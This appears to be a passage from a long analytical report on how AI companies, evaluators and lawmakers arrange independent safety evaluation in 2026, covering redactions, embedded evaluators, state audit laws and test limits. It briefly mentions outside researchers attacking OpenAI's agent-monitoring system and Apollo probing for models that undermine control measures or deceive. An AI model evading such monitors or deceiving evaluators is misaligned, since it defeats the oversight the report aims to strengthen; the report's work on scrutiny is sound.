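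Many redactions have been harmless. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had left out of its GPT-5 report: some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

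Anthropic has also let METR judge redactions in its own reports. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria in its review of a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of such a review still can't see the redacted text, but an outside evaluator has read it.

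Other arrangements gave readers less information. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found serious weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal on their own whether it had. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

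An evaluator's right to say that something was redacted burdens the company very little and helps readers a lot. Without this right, a reader who finds no mention of a problem can't tell whether the evaluator looked and found nothing or found something and had to leave it out.

These terms can affect an evaluator's future findings, though not those it has already made. METR and Redwood acknowledged that while drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, they were conscious that they might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

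### The negotiations of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in an essay on 12 September 2026. He promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access for evaluators the same day, and within days his company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. On 29 September, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but did not specify how such reviews should work.

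Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they had agreed to promote AI to other firms and to train 30,000 people on Anthropic's model Claude. In March 2026 Accenture had launched a security product that ran on Claude. Accenture also expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

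On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. The signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies, not to be owned or controlled by them, and to accept no payment that depended on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to have broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation.

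Accenture seems to fail the condition on commercial business. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own test, which is that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass that test, since it is a large firm with many other clients. But an Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would still be criticising a product that their colleagues sell.

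Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly by saying the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. It also had a practical problem, because embedding evaluators requires people and the independent nonprofits had very few to spare.

#### Control over publication

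Reuters reported in mid-October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major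 redactions.

Both replies are compatible with much of the report. Anthropic describes its current talks and confirms that new firms would need approval. OpenAI's denial concerns the full text, so OpenAI could still have a large say over particular passages.

#### The three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

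The two accounts could both be true. An employee can break a rule on sensitive information by giving evaluators something the company had not cleared, while sincerely believing the evaluators needed it. Nobody has published enough about what the three shared to show whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. Either way, the effect on other employees may be much the same. Frightened staff are less likely to tell an evaluator that a set of records is incomplete, which could make future evaluations less accurate.

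### What the companies and evaluators agreed

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

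Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that the company is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

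METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said its partnerships with other evaluators were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These evaluators presumably include Accenture, the one with the commercial ties, which would so far have had less access and freedom to publish than METR.

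On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months at OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine the measures meant to keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is smaller than it had proposed.

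The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

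That last right makes the rule much less restrictive. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether the missing fact was serious.

Critics focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it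 won't be enough* (2026).

Thezvi welcomed the pilots but thought they fell well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also saw them as a retreat. The critics seem to be right about access, since employees normally have Slack and don't need permission to talk to one another. Whether the pilots were a retreat depends on what comes next. OpenAI titled its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

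OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Its role is closer to that of a contractor helping to fix the product than that of an evaluator reporting on it.

### How much secrecy the companies can justify

The companies have good reasons for some of these controls. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model and its training methods has information that a rival would pay a lot for. Many evaluators work with several companies, and their staff may later join one of them. Anthropic also argues that publishing exactly how it speeds up its research would help others speed up theirs, which would increase the danger that the evaluation was meant to assess.

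Security is also a concern, because small nonprofits have fewer defences than AI companies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company that had given METR the records of an unreleased model might still want the work done on the company's own premises and machines, as OpenAI required.

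Anthropic says it requires approval of new evaluators' reports before publication because those evaluators are inexperienced. Internal records are easy to misread. A newcomer might find a thousand alerts in a monitoring log and report a thousand attacks, without realising that a test had set off most of them. The company would be right to want a chance to correct such a mistake.

Critics mainly reply that the company decides what to redact from an evaluation of itself. A source told Reuters that what a company regards as essential intellectual property often overlaps with what an outsider needs to judge the risk. A company could redact only trade secrets, in good faith, and still remove most of the evidence that it was taking a risk. It also chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite one back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies therefore "have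 all the bargaining power". Conditions intended to stop leaks can also affect the findings. The companies have discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work, and staff may be less candid with evaluators in front of a colleague.

Each of the companies' reasons justifies less control than the most they have sought. Protecting a trade secret may require removing a number or a description of a method, but it rarely requires approval over a conclusion, and it never requires hiding the fact that something was removed. The risk that a newcomer will make mistakes justifies giving the company a chance to comment, and perhaps to publish a reply, but a veto would also let it block a correct report. Security justifies rules about machines and buildings. The terms that METR obtained from Anthropic in October come close to these narrower controls, but the first tier does not.

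The critics' case also has limits. Full publication would sometimes do harm, and companies would probably refuse access to an evaluator that insisted on it. The public learned most of what it knows about the Hugging Face break-in and the pace of research at Anthropic from evaluators who accepted imperfect terms.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The most revealing test of such terms so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI models substantially speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. The project began before Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and was separate from it. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

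METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year.

#### What METR saw

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's account of the evidence it had about Anthropic. This included scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, figures on computing and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld some information that it judged too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people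 on the subject, spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for METR. Their help surely improved the work, but it also meant that METR relied partly on the company's staff to decide what was relevant.

Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, and that the internal models rule this out. An outsider who was free to publish anything but had no access to those models could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the rate of progress.

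METR also reported that its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it had little confidence in its latest view. If Anthropic had ended the project after three weeks, METR might have published a different conclusion in good faith.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

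METR wrote in its statement on the redactions that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Uncutnews.ch reprinted the statement in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said they protected commercially sensitive information and denied others "a roadmap" for going faster. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice. He also wrote that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, and that many matched his own.

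#### Where METR disagreed with the company

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR has criticised two of them on this subject. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of people using its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. METR was criticising the argument for the conclusion, which could still have been right.

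Anthropic stated in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR reviewed both the public report and a private version. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported.

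METR's "about twice as fast" and Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's headline figure compares the pace in October with the pace before October 2025, whatever the cause of the change. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for between half and all of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then be between 1 and 1.5 times the old one, so AI would be making research between 1.33 (2 ÷ 1.5) and 2 times as fast. Most of that range fits what Anthropic said in August.

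METR also based its criticism partly on the private version and other data that outsiders can't see. It found interviews and surveys at Anthropic consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but difficult to interpret. Staff using the best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, far above any estimate of the company's overall progress. So readers can learn that METR thought the August report's estimate was too low, but they can't work out by how much or check whether METR was right.

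#### What a reader without access can conclude

The claim that progress sped up has the best public evidence behind it. METR published an estimate that scores on an index of test results rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. McCandlish, who has seen the evidence, broadly agrees that AI is speeding up the work but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

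His agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the finding were plainly bad for Anthropic. The finding was embarrassing because Anthropic had just called for a slowdown and METR thought the estimate in its risk report was too low. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast.

The index has weaknesses that the confidence interval doesn't account for. It is Anthropic's own version of a public index and concentrates on tasks with answers that can be checked. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. In an invented example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the ratio is 1.9. But if 13 points a year would have been normal for a company like Anthropic, the later pace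 is only about 1.5 times normal.

Readers have much less evidence for judging the other conclusions. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up, but readers would need figures that Anthropic considers commercially sensitive to check this. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. On these points the public must rely on the judgement of a few people who saw the evidence, were not paid by the company and disagreed somewhat among themselves. This is better than having only the company's account, but an error in METR's reasoning could still go unnoticed. Thezvi suggests that Congress demand the full report, which would at least let somebody else read the withheld material.

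## Laws and proposals on who selects and pays AI evaluators

American states began to pass laws on the outside evaluation of AI in 2026, while developers and evaluators were still negotiating their own contracts. The laws mostly leave the developer to choose and pay its evaluator. They differ more on whether anyone has to hire an evaluator at all, and on who judges the evaluator's competence.

| Law or bill | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who judges its competence |
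|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody named |
| California SB 813: voluntary | Any company that wants an assessment | Usually that company, at market rates | A state agency, under criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405: register of auditors from 2029 | Not specified | Not specified, but auditors may accept reasonable pay | Auditors describe their own credentials |
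| Connecticut HB 5222: voluntary pilot | Typically the company | Typically the company | The state's consumer protection department |
| Federal FRONTIER Act: not passed | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The Department of Commerce, with expert panels |

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly passed the strictest of these laws, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, call this the first time an American government has required an outside check on an AI company's safety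 claims.

The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Under these rules, the auditor still has an incentive to win next year's contract. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm has one if it sells services built on a developer's model but owns no shares in the developer.

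The Act gives the auditor better access than most evaluators have had under voluntary contracts. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so readers would usually know that something was missing.

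The Act requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for such auditors. In their view, the large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but still need to add AI expertise. The specialist evaluation groups have that expertise, but they test models and don't normally audit compliance.

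The two writers co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession of this kind, but the text of the Act supports their point about qualifications. Their suggestion that the Act excludes groups with research ties to developers is less convincing. The Act forbids a financial interest, and a group like METR, which takes no payment from developers, might not have one.

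In practice, the developer will judge whether its own auditor is competent. The audit is also fairly narrow, since it checks whether the developer followed its own framework. That framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets risk thresholds and secures its models, but the Act doesn't set how strict the thresholds must be. A developer could therefore write a lax framework, follow it exactly and pass the audit.

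### Licensed organisations that compete for clients

California and Connecticut have taken up a different idea, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces it to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's for "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. In the usual version, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several IVOs, which compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and can't rewrite detailed rules fast enough. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should keep their methods up to date.

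The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. Competition could then favour lenient verifiers, as it can wherever clients choose their own evaluators. The minimum required for a licence is likely to become the normal standard, so it matters a great deal who sets it.

#### California

SB 813, which California's governor approved on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance for conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. IVOs can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as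 long as the fees don't depend on the result.

The enacted law does not require companies to use an auditor. An earlier version, described in AI Frontiers, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. This is arguably an improvement because a court can give less weight to a lenient audit, whereas the earlier version would have given developers the same protection no matter which accredited body's standards they met.

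A companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had a material role in its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

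To register, an auditor must explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. This is close to requiring a validated range, and a truthful answer about the Crater model would have mentioned the 3-cubic-inch test pieces. But auditors can redact trade secrets from their answers, and the law doesn't require the agency to assess them. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Each audit report must also list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, though someone else may need it more.

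#### Connecticut and other states

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a pilot that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues report that the IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and that companies can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot gives the state a chance to compare several verifiers before it licenses more.

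Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill introduced in Ohio would license IVOs for whichever risks they chose to assess. An IVO would presumably choose the risks it had tests for, so the most worrying risks could end up with no IVO to assess them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

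The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two tiers. Developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to hire an auditor each year, on much the same terms as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by a licensed IVO, which Kalkar and colleagues say would take place every six months.

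Before granting a licence, an official in the Department of Commerce would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry. The official would also have to find every element of the IVO's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assessed were acceptably safe, which the bill defines as having expected benefits that outweigh their catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how anybody could make that second finding with confidence today, because they would have to know which tests are enough to rule out an unacceptable chance of disaster.

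An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry out the fix. This would give IVOs a reason to look hard for faults. It would also give them a reason to list every fault they can imagine, which would protect them but make their reports less useful. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead have given IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

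The federal bill could displace the Illinois audit before it starts. According to a BillTrack50 summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing obligations on AI developers. Even without that override, Illinois allows developers to comply by following a federal law with equivalent requirements, once the state has designated that law.

### When the licensing body can't judge either

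A licence is meant to help people who can't judge an evaluator themselves by having the licensing body do it for them. If that body lacks the expertise, it has the same problem as a sponsor that can't check its contractor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 firms apply for a licence and only 10 are competent. An expert licensing body approves 9 of the competent firms and 2 of the others, so about 82% of licensed firms are competent (9 ÷ 11). A body that can only check whether the paperwork is complete approves 9 from each group, so 50% of licensed firms are competent, the same share as among the applicants. The public may then be worse off than with no licences, because 9 incompetent firms have the state's approval and buyers have less reason to ask questions. Even the 2 incompetent firms approved by the expert body could matter a lot if they charge the least and developers choose their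 own evaluators.

There is still a good case for licensing. Thousands of hospitals and banks can't each employ someone who understands AI testing, but one agency could employ a few such people for all of them. The agency would also see many evaluators' work and could learn which of them miss problems. It needs their results to do that, but California's IVOs have to report each year only on their methods, governance, funding and any changes to their application. The agency could therefore keep an IVO designated for years without learning from these reports how often the IVO had been wrong.

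The laws and bills differ in how they handle a government agency's lack of expertise in judging evaluators. Illinois does not license evaluators, so its agencies don't have to judge them. AB 1405 leaves that judgment to readers of its register. An earlier version of SB 813 provided for a special commission on AI standards and safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted version relies on the Government Operations Agency, which must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

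The companies' engineers probably know as much about the subject as anyone, and each has a reason to object to a criterion that would favour a rival. But all the companies benefit from a standard that is easy to meet, and their engineers would be helping to write the rules for the people who examine their companies. In American procurement law, the term for a contractor doing this is *biased ground rules*.

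The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. This is probably the best answer in any of the texts, because a panel on biological weapons can include people who know what a useful test looks like. But the panels would only advise, and their members would have to come from a small field. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers, and cite a warning that shared views about AI risk could become a "monoculture". A panel from that pool might approve a method because all its members had been trained to use that method.

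### A pooled fund

None of these laws takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that would do so. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies situations that call for an independent assessment. They argue that demand for these assessments is growing but there is still no suitable way to pay for them.

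Under the plan, each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Top companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe between $9.5 million and $50 million. Even $50 million is only a quarter of what Anthropic has said it expects to invest each year in its evaluation work with Accenture, which is $200 million.

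The fund would stop a developer from seeking out a lenient assessor. The industry could still influence the fund, because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The plan also has no way to make a company keep paying if it dislikes the assessors' findings.

The fund's managers would have to be able to recognize good work. Koivula and Tlaie suggest entry requirements, such as a record of *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and a list of approved methods that is updated as the technology changes. But someone has to decide when a method has stopped working. In the Gujarat trial, engineering colleges could repeat the auditors' measurements. A fund for AI assessments would need a comparable check.

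Kalkar and colleagues, who also favour a common fund, would use part of it to settle disputes. If a company contested a finding on technical grounds, the fund's administrator would choose one or more IVOs that had no part in the original assessment to review the finding, and pay them from a protected reserve. The administrator would then get an expert second opinion without having to be an expert. But companies seldom contest a favourable report, so this procedure would mostly correct false alarms. To catch more false passes, the administrator would also have to send some favourable reports for review.

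### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing developer-chosen verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. Every developer would need a policy to cover the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would have to assess the risk to set a premium. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, while an ordinary evaluator has much less to lose from the same mistake.

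Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year (both numbers are invented). The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to break even on average. If a lenient evaluator convinces it that the chance is only 0.5%, it might charge $6 million and lose an average of $14 million a year. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to hire a strict evaluator and check the evaluator's work.

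Insurers have done this before. Malackowski and Malackowski describe how an insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, which were burning down buildings. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to an association that businessmen formed after a fatal explosion in 1865 to inspect and insure steam boilers. These fires and boiler explosions were limited in size and, unlike an AI catastrophe, common enough for insurers to learn from.

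When losses are rare, an insurer can be wrong for a long time without noticing. In the example, it has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a claim (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). By then it would have collected $60 million and would look well run. A more careful rival that charged $22 million would probably have lost the customer. Developers would still choose among competing firms, and they would often choose the most optimistic insurer.

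An insurer, like any evaluator, can't lose more than it owns. Illinois counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes at least $1 billion in damage, with no upper limit, so an insurer with $5 billion has too little reason to prevent the worst cases. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to reward companies for good assessments, but they acknowledge that this depends on strong liability laws and is difficult because AI risks are global. Insurers also seem wary, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle their requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

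Insurance has one real advantage over the other schemes: the insurer loses money when it misjudges an evaluator, so it should try to become competent at judging them. For more frequent and limited harms, such as data leaks or faulty software, it would probably succeed, because it would soon learn from claims which evaluators were reliable. For catastrophic risks, it would have little more to learn from than a government agency has.

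### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Higher levels require the auditor to have more access, make fewer assumptions and review the whole organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

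They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all leading AI. The second would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A hospital that read "level 1" on a report would know that the auditor had taken a good deal on trust, which it might not have learned from a 60-page document.

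The levels don't determine who picks or pays the auditor, but the same paper recommends standard terms to stop companies from choosing whichever auditor will be most favourable, and urges work on other ways to pay auditors. A level could also mislead buyers, because an auditor with excellent access can still use a test outside its validated range, and a buyer who can't judge the audit also can't tell whether the auditor deserved the level it claimed.

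Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audit quality. A specialised body could build expertise that a general state agency probably never will, especially if it examined finished audits as well as applications.

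It would have to recruit from the same small pool as the developers and the evaluators, and the government would still need someone who could judge whether its standards were good. But the government would need that judgment only when the standards changed, not for every audit. It could assemble a panel of outside experts, including some from fields such as aviation or medicine who had no stake in any AI company.

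## What an AI safety evaluation does and does not cover

Whoever oversees AI evaluators has to judge their tests as well as their independence. A typical evaluation ends in a short claim, for instance that a model can't yet carry out a cyberattack without human help. The evaluator gets there in five steps:

- It chooses tasks that stand in for the danger and sets up an environment in which the model can attempt them.
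- It runs the tasks on a particular version of the model.
- It gives the model tools, time and instructions that should draw out its best performance, which evaluators call *elicitation*.
- It turns the results into a score.
- It infers from the score what the model would do outside the test.

Every step of an evaluation fixes some of the test conditions, and the resulting claim is an extrapolation wherever the system is used under different ones. A careful evaluator will list the main differences next to the result, but the sponsor still has to understand what they mean for its decision.

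### Tests that are too easy for the newest models

METR's best-known measurements estimate how long a task an AI model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR takes tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and, for most of them, pays human experts to do them so that it knows how long they take. A model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

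P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

The method needs tasks that the model fails, because b is hard to estimate from only a few failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longest tasks take 16 hours and the model completes 90% of them. From that same score, the formula gives a horizon of 144 hours if b is 1 and about 623 hours if b is 0.6.

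METR ran into this problem in 2026. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the best models could do almost all of its tasks, even in its expanded set. In March, METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but had changed earlier models' less. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

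METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks let METR measure more capable models for a while. But METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

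*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post about an OpenAI model, estimates how long a task the model can manage without writing out its reasoning. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the uncertainty is extreme, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit. The model had scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) used for the estimate.

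A sponsor that wants to know whether a model is below a dangerous level of ability needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but a test on which the model solves nearly every task gives only a lower limit. If the dangerous level is the ability to complete 40-hour tasks, a model that can complete tasks of up to 20 hours and one that can complete tasks of up to 200 hours could get almost the same score on tasks of a few hours.

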